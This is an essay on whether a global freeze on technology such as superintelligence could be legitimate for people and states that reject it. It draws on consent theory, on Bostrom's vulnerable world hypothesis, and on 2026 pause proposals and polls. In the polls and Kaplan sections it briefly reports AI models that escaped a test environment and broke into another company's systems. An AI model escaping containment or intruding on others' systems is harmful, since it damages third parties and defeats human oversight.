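# Could a Global Technology Freeze Be Legitimate If Many People and States Reject It?

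## What is a global technology freeze, and what would make one legitimate?

A global technology freeze is an enforced worldwide halt to developing a technology beyond some point, either for a set time or permanently. The most discussed candidate today is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, but a freeze could also apply to a line of nuclear or biological research. A freeze would cover everyone, including dissenters, a term used here for any person, people or state that rejects it.

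Political philosophers have argued for centuries about what entitles some people to make rules for others who never agreed to them. Most of that debate concerns a state and its own citizens. A global freeze raises the same problem between states and for everyone living in them, and there is no world government to which anyone could have agreed.

### What a freeze stops, for how long, and who enforces it

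Freezes can differ in what they stop, how long they last, who decides on them and how somebody enforces them.

A freeze can be as narrow as one technique. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests discouraging research into laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could let a country make bomb fuel in a smaller plant with less energy. A freeze can also cover a whole field. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and the US government closes every university physics department. The broadest freeze is general relinquishment, a halt to all technical progress. Bostrom counts scientific ideas and ways of organizing people as technology, so this would end almost all invention everywhere. He thinks it is unrealistic and that, if anyone achieved it, the resulting "permanent stagnation"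 would itself be a catastrophe.

A narrow freeze depends on somebody identifying the dangerous technology in advance. The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks this is feasible in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom. He proposes mapping the whole tree of possible technologies, finding the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them, and only then deciding what to suppress. He says critics who think the tree is too large to map bear the burden of proof. That may be fair when deciding whether to fund the mapping, but it is much less fair once somebody uses the map to shut down another person's work.

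A freeze can last for a fixed term, forever, or until something happens. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would turn out to be a moratorium if those conditions were eventually met and a permanent ban if they never were, so nobody can know when signing which one they are supporting. Much depends on who certifies that the conditions have been met, but the conditions leave that open, along with who would enforce the prohibition.

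The decision to freeze a technology might come from a treaty conference, an existing body such as the United Nations Security Council, a coalition of strong states, or one state with a big enough technical lead to dictate terms. Enforcement might mean licenses and background checks for laboratory staff, or inspections and the seizure of equipment. Bostrom describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", to show what the worst cases might require. In it, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, software monitors the feed, and officers can send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that if this cost around $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1 percent of world economic output.

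These features determine how much dissenters stand to lose. Under a five-year moratorium on one kind of AI system, with a vote on renewal, dissenters lose time in one line of work and get another chance to win the argument, though someone dying of a disease that the technology might have cured could lose their chance of survival. Under permanent general relinquishment, dissenters and their descendants lose every later invention, with no required date for reconsidering the decision. An argument could therefore justify the moratorium but fall far short of justifying relinquishment.

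### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument that some technologies might have to be stopped everywhere is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. No one has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent illegal acts on their territory, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more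 than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom is unsure whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His general remedy is much stronger policing and global governance, which he thinks would make it safe to go on inventing. He also warns that these could protect despots from rebellion or let a pernicious ideology permanently capture a world government, and he gives no overall verdict on them. The hypothesis therefore offers a reason to want worldwide control but does not settle who would have the right to exercise it.

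### Legitimacy, and what people confuse it with

Legitimacy is the moral right to make and enforce a decision for others. People often confuse a freeze's legitimacy with its benefits, its legality, or its acceptance by most of the world.

Following John Locke, the political philosopher A. John Simmons (1999) argues in *Justification and Legitimacy* that a state's benefits may justify having it, but its right to rule any particular person depends on its dealings with that person, and for Locke on the person's consent. Simmons compares the state to a business, which can be efficient and generous and treat its willing clients impeccably, yet still have no right to make you a client and send you the bill. A state can therefore be legitimate with respect to one inhabitant but not another. By the same reasoning, even if a freeze saved the world, its enforcers might still lack the right to rule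 the people who refused it.

Simmons acknowledges that many contemporary philosophers, in the spirit of Immanuel Kant, use the same arguments to justify a state and to establish its right to rule. He replies to Kant that someone who stays out of an already secure society, and respects its members' rights, poses only a minor threat that the members can easily counter. That objection is much weaker when the outsider is a state building something that might kill everyone.

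A freeze can be legal without being legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*, states' legal obligations to each other come only from treaties they have joined, customary law, and a few prohibitions on the gravest wrongs, such as genocide and slavery. If every government signed a freeze, it would be lawful. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that these signatures would not be enough to give an international body the right to rule, because many governments systematically violate their own citizens' rights, and the consent of an illegitimate government cannot make an institution legitimate.

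Many social scientists use "legitimacy" to mean acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the sociologist Max Weber counted a regime as legitimate when its participants believe in its authority. Buchanan and Keohane think international institutions will thrive only if democratic publics have this belief. But Simmons points out that if belief were enough for legitimacy, a state could acquire the right to rule by indoctrinating its subjects. If a survey found that nine people in ten approved of a freeze, that would be good evidence that it could last, but poor evidence of what its enforcers are entitled to do to people who don't approve.

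Legitimacy also requires less than justice does. Buchanan and Keohane argue that people disagree so much about justice that they could not support any common institution if each insisted on a fully just one. Showing that a freeze distributes its burdens unfairly is therefore not enough to show that it is illegitimate. On their account, a freeze would be illegitimate if it persistently violated the least controversial human rights.

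### What the right would include

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes stronger and weaker claims to legitimacy. The weakest is a permission to issue orders and back them with force. If the enforcers of a freeze have only this permission, they do no wrong by seizing a laboratory's machines, but the laboratory's owners may also do no wrong by hiding them.

A stronger claim is that the deciding body has the power to create duties. Suppose it limits the computing that anyone may use to train an AI. If it has this power, its decision gives a laboratory a moral duty to keep to the limit and let inspectors in, even if the staff think the limit is silly. Philosophers call this reason to comply content-independent, because it comes from who issued the order and does not depend on its merits.

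The full claim to legitimacy adds a right to be obeyed. If the body that sets the limit has this right, a laboratory that breaks the limit wrongs that body, apart from any danger it creates. Some theorists think rulers and subjects can have this relation only if they recognize each other as free and equal.

A dissenter could accept that the enforcers are permitted to try to stop the work, but nothing more, and still believe that dissenters are permitted to try to get around them. That would be a weak basis for a freeze that has to last for decades and relies on scientists to report what they know.

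Buchanan and Keohane hold global institutions to less than the full standard of legitimacy, partly because these institutions generally do not wield coercive power. Under their milder standard, officials must be morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and the people subject to the rules must have reasons, independent of the rules' content, to follow them or at least not interfere. A freeze with its own inspectors and seizures would be more like a state, so its defenders cannot simply rely on the milder standard. They might try to avoid the problem by leaving force to national governments, much as the Security Council authorizes states to fight and the World Trade Organization permits an injured state to retaliate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear whether this makes an institution easier to justify, since the effects on people's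 lives are profound whoever enforces the rules.

### Whose dissent?

Suppose the world consists of three countries and 100 million people, and two of the governments sign a treaty to freeze superintelligence everywhere.

| Country | Population | Government | Response to the treaty | Citizens in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldova | 60 million | Elected | Signs after a referendum | 33 million |
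| Beresk | 30 million | Dictatorship | Signs in return for a loan | 6 million |
| Corra | 10 million | Elected | Refuses | 7 million |

Governments that rule 90 percent of the world's people have agreed to the freeze, but only 46 percent of people want it. Corra's government is the only one that rejects it, yet 51 million of the 54 million people who oppose it live in countries that signed.

Their complaints differ. An Aldovan opponent lost a fair vote and can campaign to reverse it. A Bereskan opponent never had a vote, and by Buchanan and Keohane's reasoning the dictator's signature does nothing to make up for that. Corra's government can object that outsiders are overriding an elected parliament, though on this question the parliament is at odds with most of its voters. If the other two countries impose the freeze on Corra, they give 7 million Corrans the policy they want, by a route those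 Corrans may resent. (Whether wanting a policy counts as consenting to it is a separate problem.)

Even a democratic government can consent to a treaty without its people's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters have little influence over treaty negotiations, and that poor states often sign because they would suffer most without an agreement. It gives the main reply as well, which is that states, for all their faults, are more accountable to the people living in them than any other existing institution. That is a reason to give weight to what governments decide, but it doesn't mean that a Bereskan who dissents has agreed.

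The table leaves out future people, who cannot accept or reject a freeze. A five-year moratorium would hardly affect most of them. A permanent freeze would eventually bind only them, but a catastrophe that a freeze could have prevented might stop them from ever being born. Supporters and opponents of a freeze can both claim to speak for future people without being able to ask them what they want.

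Even if the two governments had the right to make the treaty, their enforcers might lack the right to act on it. The signatories could reach a fair decision and then hand enforcement to Beresk's secret police, who answer to nobody. Or they could set up a careful inspectorate, with courts to hear complaints, and one of its teams could break into an Aldovan student's home on a tip it knew to be false. The decision would still be legitimate in both cases. The secret police have no right to enforce anything, whereas the inspectorate has a right to do its job but acts wrongly in raiding the student's home. If the signatories had no right to decide for Corra, however, even the most scrupulous inspection there would be wrongful.

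### The hold-out

Most rules, such as tax laws, still work when a few people break them, but a freeze may fail completely if one capable laboratory keeps developing the technology. If that laboratory is in Corra, Corra is a hold-out, a party whose refusal to join could by itself defeat the purpose of a joint arrangement.

Bostrom thinks that if a single malicious use of a biological technology could kill billions, the world could not accept even one state that failed to impose the necessary controls. He would call that state delinquent even if it refused out of respect for its citizens' constitutional right to privacy. Simmons reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. On the Lockean view he defends, if a scheme would fail merely because unwilling people did not take part, that is an argument that it has no right to coerce them. Yet he also says that people may decline to join an arrangement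 essential to others' well-being only if it can succeed without them, and a freeze that needs every state cannot succeed without the hold-out. Perhaps the two remarks are consistent if a hold-out has a duty to join that nobody else has the right to enforce. Supporters of a freeze could hardly accept that, because the hold-out would then continue the work the freeze was meant to stop.

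## Who supports a freeze, and who rejects it?

By December 2026 many scientists, politicians and AI company staff had called for limits on AI development, but neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, had agreed to a freeze. Either country could defeat a freeze by refusing to join. Opposition among everyone else is harder to measure, partly because people who talk about "slowing down" AI want different things. Some want to prohibit superintelligence, some want to pause work on advanced AI, and some only want the world to be able to slow down later.

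### Prohibition, pause, or the means to slow down

The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that he signed it alongside the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and over 800 other prominent figures. He wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states for a worldwide ban.

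The statement requires "strong public buy-in" to lift the prohibition, but not to impose it. If opinion were evenly split, the prohibition would stay. Supporters can reply that superintelligence would endanger everyone, so the people who want to build it should have to win the public over. But a dissenter could fairly ask why a worldwide prohibition, which also affects everyone, doesn't need the same public support. The statement also doesn't specify which public counts or how much support is strong.

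The campaigner Miotti urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). On the same day in September 2026, US lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill is stricter on paper than the 2025 statement because no finding of safety would end the ban. But a later Congress could repeal it, and a US law would not by itself stop a laboratory in China.

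A temporary pause can cover more than a ban on superintelligence. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* lists a call for a moratorium on "frontier AI", the usual name for the most advanced systems of the day. A moratorium on all of these systems could stop work on models that are far from superintelligence, which could give more people a reason to object.

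Some people support a pause only if everyone joins. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said a real pause would need companies in several countries, above all the US and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a unilateral American pause but backed a global one that includes China, according to *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. He put the chances of China joining at "very low" but said "we should try", and thought a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety.

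According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement by laboratory staff, did not ask any company to slow down. It said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories' main worry was AI that designs its own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

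By September the text had more than 1,300 signatories, some of whom want more than it asks for. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, said that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories are good evidence that people who build these systems are worried, but it would be a mistake to count them as supporters of a freeze.

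World leaders discussed AI at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026. Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, summarized the week in the institute's *Statement*. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Clément Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. None of these proposals amounts to a freeze. Even if the declaration had called for one, it would have had the backing of only about 11 percent of the UN's 193 members. The other 171 may oppose the declaration, doubt its wording, or not have considered the matter.

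Aguirre asked every country to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves itself. He also wanted countries to close their markets to companies that fail basic safety requirements. Closing markets could put pressure on a foreign laboratory without anyone claiming a right to govern it, although one that doesn't need foreign customers could ignore the pressure.

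### What the American and Chinese governments have said

The US government has refused a pause. On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which quotes the remark, points out that Bessent's reason depends on China. If China agreed to stop, he would need another reason to refuse, though he might well have one. Two weeks later at the UN, President Donald Trump went further and rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

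The same administration has been willing to restrict AI at home. Nolan reports that two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were off the market for several weeks so that the company could comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model. So the American objection is partly to letting foreigners decide which AI is too dangerous to release.

China's position is less clear. On December 8, 2026, a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China would agree to coordinated measures to slow AI development, of the kind Amodei had just described. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not say whether it would. She said that China had noted the remarks and supported in-depth discussion of AI safety at the UN and elsewhere, according to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal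 draws response from China* (2026) quotes her as calling for "a global governance framework based on broad consensus".

Another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, had already taken this position in September. Responding to American calls for a slowdown, he asked for a framework built on "broad-based consensus" with the UN as the main channel, and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

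If "broad consensus" requires every major power to agree, China and the US each have a veto, and the American refusal already rules out a freeze. If it requires most countries to agree, a large coalition could approve a freeze over American or Chinese objections. China has said how it would like the world to decide, but not what it would accept if the world decided on a freeze.

### What polls can and cannot show

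Polls suggest that caution about superintelligence is popular in the United States and Britain. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults shortly before publishing its 2025 statement and found that 64 percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or nobody should until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favored fast, unregulated development. In January 2025, YouGov polled more than 2,000 British adults for ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded, and 60 percent favored a law against developing AI smarter than humans.

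In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries a more general question for *How People Around the World View AI*. Respondents said whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned, 16 percent were more excited, and 42 percent were equally both. The share more concerned ranged from 50 percent in the United States to 16 percent in South Korea. These figures are limited evidence about support for a freeze, since people can worry about jobs or fake videos without having a view on superintelligence.

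The 36 percent of Americans outside the 64 percent majority include people who are unsure and people who would accept strict regulation, so they are not all dissenters. The majority is also less united than it looks, because some of its members would want to end the freeze if scientists certified superintelligence as safe, while others would never allow it.

The larger problem is that these questions leave out enforcement. A person can agree that nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe without having thought about who would inspect data centers, what would happen to a country that refused, or whether to keep the freeze going if a rival cheated. Support would probably fall if the questions mentioned these details, though nobody knows how far. The sponsors of the American and British polls also campaign for restrictions, which is a reason to look closely at the wording, though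 it doesn't make the answers false.

All three polls were taken before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Opinion may have shifted since. Pew's 25 countries also did not include China, which has about a sixth of the world's people. They cannot vote out their government if it accepts or refuses a freeze against their wishes.

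### Four grounds for rejecting a freeze

People reject a freeze because they doubt the danger, want the benefits, fear a rival, or distrust whoever would enforce it. Many have more than one of these reasons, but separating them helps because an argument against one may not work against another.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford about the social and economic impact of AI, doubts the danger of superintelligence. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, he argues that intelligence is a range of skills that can't be measured on a single scale, that self-improvement always runs into a limit, and that computers have no goals beyond the ones people give them. "AIs don't 'want' anything at all," he writes. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in supports his view, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced attacks,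 and the model finished its task and reported back.

Kaplan's argument is weaker than he thinks. Self-improvement may well have a limit, but a limit far above human ability would be no comfort. And a system that breaks into another company to complete its task has already done harm, whether or not it wanted anything for itself. Still, if Kaplan is right, a freeze would impose large costs for nothing. He also has a practical objection that doesn't depend on doubting the danger. He says no clear test separates superintelligence from present systems, so an effective ban would have to stop all related research. Better evidence and a precise definition might win over some people who share these doubts.

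Kaplan also wants AI's benefits and warns that "hampering AI development might inadvertently block us from precisely the tools we need." He imagines a universal vaccine and AI-driven cars that prevent most of the million or more road deaths each year. The strength of this objection depends on what a freeze covers. A ban on superintelligence alone could leave self-driving cars untouched, whereas a moratorium on all frontier AI might delay medical research. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, notes that some countries gain more than others from faster AI development. Many investors also have a stake, as roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

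Rivalry between countries is another reason some oppose a freeze. In September 2026, Trump played down calls to slow AI by saying that the US was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Axios compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all slowed down together, but anyone who slows down alone may lose.

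If both governments see it that way, each would prefer a joint stop to a race, and reliable verification could give both what they want. Bessent's remark is consistent with that preference, but Trump's is not. A government that expects to win, and values winning more than joint restraint, has no reason to welcome a verified freeze. Even with better inspections, enforcing one would mean overriding that government's wishes.

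Chinese commentators openly distrust the people proposing limits. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei argued in the same essay for a global slowdown and for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, to keep America's lead. China's state television said that if the United States wants to talk about rules, it must first prove that they bind its own companies just as effectively. That demand is reasonable, though a government could also make it just to delay an agreement.

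People outside the United States and China also have reason for distrust. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only "a handful of AI companies" and their home governments can slow AI development. Pew also found that, in the median country, 37 percent of people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27 percent trusted China. Someone who accepts every warning about superintelligence might therefore still reject a freeze run by either country, and further proof of the danger would not answer that objection.

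## Can people who reject a freeze be said to consent to it?

The simplest reason someone must obey a rule is that they agreed to it. That reason doesn't apply to a person who has always rejected the rule, unless consent covers more than saying yes. Philosophers have proposed that it might also include staying in a place, what people would agree to under fair conditions, or what they ought to agree to.

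Suppose Mara runs an AI laboratory in Corra, the country in the earlier example whose government refuses the treaty. She has publicly opposed the freeze from the start. If she can be said to consent in some sense, most other dissenters probably can too.

### Actual consent

Locke argues in his *Second Treatise of Government* that people are naturally free and equal, so no one can come under another's political power "without his own consent". They leave this condition by agreeing unanimously to form a community. In doing so, each also agrees to accept the majority's decisions, because a community that needed everyone's agreement for every decision would dissolve almost at once. The majority can then bind the minority, but only within the group that agreed to unite. Locke thinks any number of people may form such a group because doing so leaves everyone else as free as before.

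On this argument, laboratories that want a freeze may bind themselves to one but may not impose it on Mara, who never joined them and would clearly be less free than before.

The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff sets a higher standard in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). He defines the state by its claim to a right to rule, and says a person's primary obligation is autonomy, which means making the final decision about what to do. Anyone who obeys a law just because it is the law leaves that decision to somebody else. Wolff finds only one arrangement that avoids this conflict, a unanimous vote by everybody on every law, because each person then obeys only laws they have chosen.

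Under that rule, Mara or anyone else could defeat a worldwide freeze with one vote, and people who fear superintelligence would have to live with a technology they never agreed to either.

Wolff's view still allows Mara to cooperate. He imagines a sinking ship on which everyone is obeying the captain's orders about the lifeboats. A passenger may decide to follow them too, because disobedience would cause confusion, but she would do the same if everyone were obeying another passenger's orders. Mara might close her laboratory for a similar reason, if she thought open defiance would set off a dangerous scramble. She would not be accepting anyone's right to command her, and she could reopen the laboratory as soon as she judged the consequences differently.

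A less demanding theory of consent gives the same result. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, requires only that people consent intentionally, knowingly and voluntarily. He finds that most people have never been in a situation where it was appropriate to expressly consent to their government. Voting usually doesn't count as consent either, because the average voter doesn't intend to consent to anything. He concludes that in most modern states consent binds only "the smallest minority of citizens".

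Simmons also separates consent from approval. Approval is an attitude, whereas consent is something a person does at a particular time, and it can still bind them after their attitude changes. If Mara had signed an agreement last year to stop advanced AI work in return for a grant, her opposition today would not cancel it. So actual consent can cover a dissenter who agreed to a freeze and later regretted it, but not one who refused throughout.

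### Tacit consent

Locke knew that few people ever expressly agree to obey a government, so he looked for consent in what they do. He says that anyone who owns or uses any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws while they do so. Owning land is enough, and so is lodging for a week or traveling on the highway. People who have consented only in this way may give up their land and leave, either to join another state or to start a new one in an unclaimed part of the world.

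The philosopher David Hume replies in *Of the Original Contract* that staying in a country can imply consent only when a person thinks the matter depends on their choice. He argues that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. Hume compares this peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he left, and who therefore doesn't freely consent to the captain's rule by staying.

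Simmons thinks that silence can be genuine consent. A company chairman proposes moving a meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections. If the board members say nothing, they have agreed to come on Tuesday. This works because five conditions hold:

1. The members know that the chairman is asking for their consent.
2. They have a reasonable time to object and know how to do it.
3. They know when that time ends.
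4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting won't have extremely harmful consequences for them.

If the chairman had told people to object by cutting off an arm, their silence would not have counted as consent. Simmons doubts that residence in a state could meet the last two conditions, even if the state formally asked each adult to choose between staying and leaving, because emigration is difficult and can be disastrous.

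The philosopher Joseph Tussman defends residence as a sign of consent where people know that staying has this meaning. He argues that an unpleasant alternative is still an alternative, and that critics confuse inconvenience with necessity. This is a serious reply to Hume's peasant, and a stronger one to a wealthy citizen who speaks three languages, but it works only if there is somewhere else to go. A worldwide freeze leaves no other country to move to and no unclaimed territory in which to start one, so Mara could not leave it even if she saved up for the journey, as Hume's peasant could at least hope to do. Enforcers could not tolerate a place outside the freeze even if one existed, because a laboratory there could defeat the freeze.

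Mara can't decline the freeze by leaving her line of work, because closing her laboratory is what the freeze demands of her. Somebody might still argue that she doesn't have to leave the planet, only her work, since Locke said that the obligation ends when the enjoyment does. But she would then be complying with the freeze, and a patient who hopes that AI will find a cure has no such work to leave.

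Two recent defenses of tacit consent don't show that Mara consents either. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which contrary evidence can rebut. Mara's public opposition would surely rebut it. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent, which excludes her. His definition might cover the many people who have never expressed a view about superintelligence. Simmons would object that silence counts as consent only after someone has asked a question, and nobody has asked most of the world about a freeze.

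### Hypothetical consent

Perhaps what Mara says now matters less than what she would say under better conditions. John Rawls's original position is the best-known version of this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, it represents justice as a general agreement by free and equal people on the basic terms of cooperation for their society. Rawls imagines the parties choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or place in society, so that none can tailor the terms to their own advantage. T. M. Scanlon instead asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject, given that everyone is looking for principles that others could accept too.

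In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked why a hypothetical agreement should count for anything. If a group had actually agreed in advance to settle disputes in a certain way, that would be a powerful argument for settling them that way. But a hypothetical contract, he objected, is no contract at all. In his example, an owner who doesn't know what a painting is worth would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. The fact that the owner would have accepted the offer on Monday doesn't entitle the buyer to the painting on Wednesday.

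Hypothetical consent seems to matter in some cases, such as when surgeons operate on an unconscious accident victim because she would have agreed. Enoch, who has studied such cases, finds it hard to see how we could do without hypothetical consent, but "perplexing" that it could make any moral difference. Whatever the explanation, the surgeons rely on what the patient would say because they can't ask her. If she is awake, competent and refusing, they can't overrule her on the grounds that she would accept if she were calmer. The same applies to Mara, who can answer for herself and rejects the freeze.

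An imagined agreement can still test the terms of a freeze. Suppose Aldova proposes closing every advanced AI laboratory except one in Aldova, which would do safety research and sell whatever else it discovered. People who didn't know whether they were Aldovans or Corrans would be unlikely to accept that. They might accept a freeze that set the same limits everywhere, ended after five years unless the parties renewed it, and shared the medical benefits of any research that continued. Mara could no longer complain that the terms favored Aldova, but she could still say she hadn't agreed to them.

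The test works less well when people disagree about the danger. A veil of ignorance hides people's own interests from them, but it doesn't tell them whether superintelligence would kill everyone. People who think it would would accept heavy burdens to prevent it, while people who share Kaplan's doubts would see no reason to accept any. Fair-minded people behind the veil could therefore still disagree about whether to have a freeze at all.

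In his 1999 essay, Simmons also objects to what Rawls and his followers build into the word "reasonable". If being reasonable includes being ready to seek a common political solution, someone who would rather stay outside any such arrangement looks unreasonable by definition. Supporters of a freeze could claim the hypothetical consent of all reasonable people in the same way, by classifying Mara as unreasonable. They would first need to show what is wrong with her reasons.

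### Normative consent

The philosopher David Estlund, in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, starts from the fact that some duties simply befall people, such as the duty to help someone in need. Many philosophers think that a duty to follow another person's orders is different and always requires consent. Estlund disagrees. His argument, which he calls normative consent, goes roughly like this:

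1. Consent is sometimes void, for example when somebody obtains it by threats.
2. Refusal can be void too, when it is wrong to refuse.
3. A void refusal leaves people where they would be if they had consented.
4. So people who wrongly refuse to accept an authority are under it anyway.

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund describes a flight attendant who takes charge after a crash and orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger can't escape her authority just by saying no, and he doesn't escape it if she never asks for his agreement. Estlund argues in *Normative consent and authority* that when refusing would have been wrong, having no chance to refuse makes no difference.

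Of these theories, normative consent comes closest to applying to Mara, because it doesn't need her to have done or said anything in favor of the freeze. That is also the main reason to doubt that it is a theory of consent. For Simmons, requiring consent protects people's freedom to choose whether to be bound, even to a good government. Normative consent removes that protection whenever refusing to be bound would be wrong. In a comment on Estlund, Edmundson (2011) argues that consent theories don't have enough of consent's virtues to justify political obligation. Estlund, replying to Edmundson and other critics, calls normative consent "a new theory of authority".

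It is also questionable whether someone who wrongly refuses to consent is bound as if they had consented. Simmons, criticizing Kant, points out that a duty to consent differs from a duty to do what that consent would have bound you to do. If a rich man wrongly refuses to pledge money to a famine fund, the fund still can't collect the money as though he had pledged it. A defender of Estlund could reply that the doctrine applies only to authority, not to pledges of money. The crash example makes that plausible, since people may die while the passenger argues.

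Even then, somebody has to show that Mara is wrong to refuse. She may be wrong if superintelligence is as dangerous as Miotti believes and the freeze would prevent it on fair terms, but not if Kaplan is right. And even if it would be wrong to refuse every effective freeze, it might still be reasonable to refuse one that hands enforcement to Beresk's secret police. Her supposed consent therefore depends on how great the danger is and how good the freeze is. Those may be good reasons to stop her, but they would be equally good without the claim that she consents.

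### Consent through governments

If Corra's government changed its mind and signed the treaty, every state in the three-country world would have consented. Mara might then seem to have consented through her government.

As Simmons says, one person can consent on behalf of another only if the other person has authorized it. Wolff accepts that an agent who votes exactly as instructed binds the person who gave the instructions, but elected representatives rarely have such instructions. Wolff imagines an election with four issues, which have three, four, two and three possible positions. That makes 72 combinations (3 × 4 × 2 × 3), but a ballot might offer only a handful of candidates. A Corran who voted for the governing party because of its farm policy has not told it what to do about AI. Wolff concludes that even a unanimous parliament binds only its own members.

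His standard is severe, since it would undermine nearly all ordinary legislation. But even if we reject it, the treaty would have little actual consent from the people it binds. The 54 million people in the example who oppose the freeze haven't consented to it. Nor have the 6 million Bereskans and 7 million Corrans who approve of it, because nobody asked them. The 33 million Aldovans who voted yes in the referendum did consent if the ballot made clear that a yes vote was an agreement to be bound. The treaty would therefore have the consent of every state but of at most a third of the people.

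Hume made a similar point about the English Revolution of 1688, when a majority of seven hundred men changed the succession to the throne for nearly ten million people. He didn't doubt that most of the ten million were content with the result, but he denied that they had been given any choice.

Negotiations between states widen the gap between a state's consent and that of its people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that large, rich states can send bigger and better-equipped teams of experts than small ones. It also describes a standard under which a treaty is legitimate if representative states negotiate it fairly, and an unreasonable refusal need not count against it. That may be a good standard for treaties, but a treaty could meet it without Mara agreeing to anything.

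### Agreeing to the procedure

People can consent to a result they dislike by agreeing beforehand to the procedure that produces it. Wolff describes a community that votes unanimously for compulsory arbitration. A member who later loses a case must accept the ruling, because she voted for the principles behind it. Locke's majority rule relies on the same idea, since everyone agrees at the outset to accept decisions that some of them will oppose.

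Wolff accepts that a promise to obey the majority, as in Locke's version, creates a duty, but he calls it "no more than voluntary slavery" and says people could just as well promise to obey a dictator chosen daily by lot. The charge of slavery seems exaggerated. Members of a trade union who agree to respect strike votes are hardly slaves, especially if they can resign. The comparison with a dictator is harder to dismiss, because if the promise is what binds people, majority rule has no special authority over anyone who never made it.

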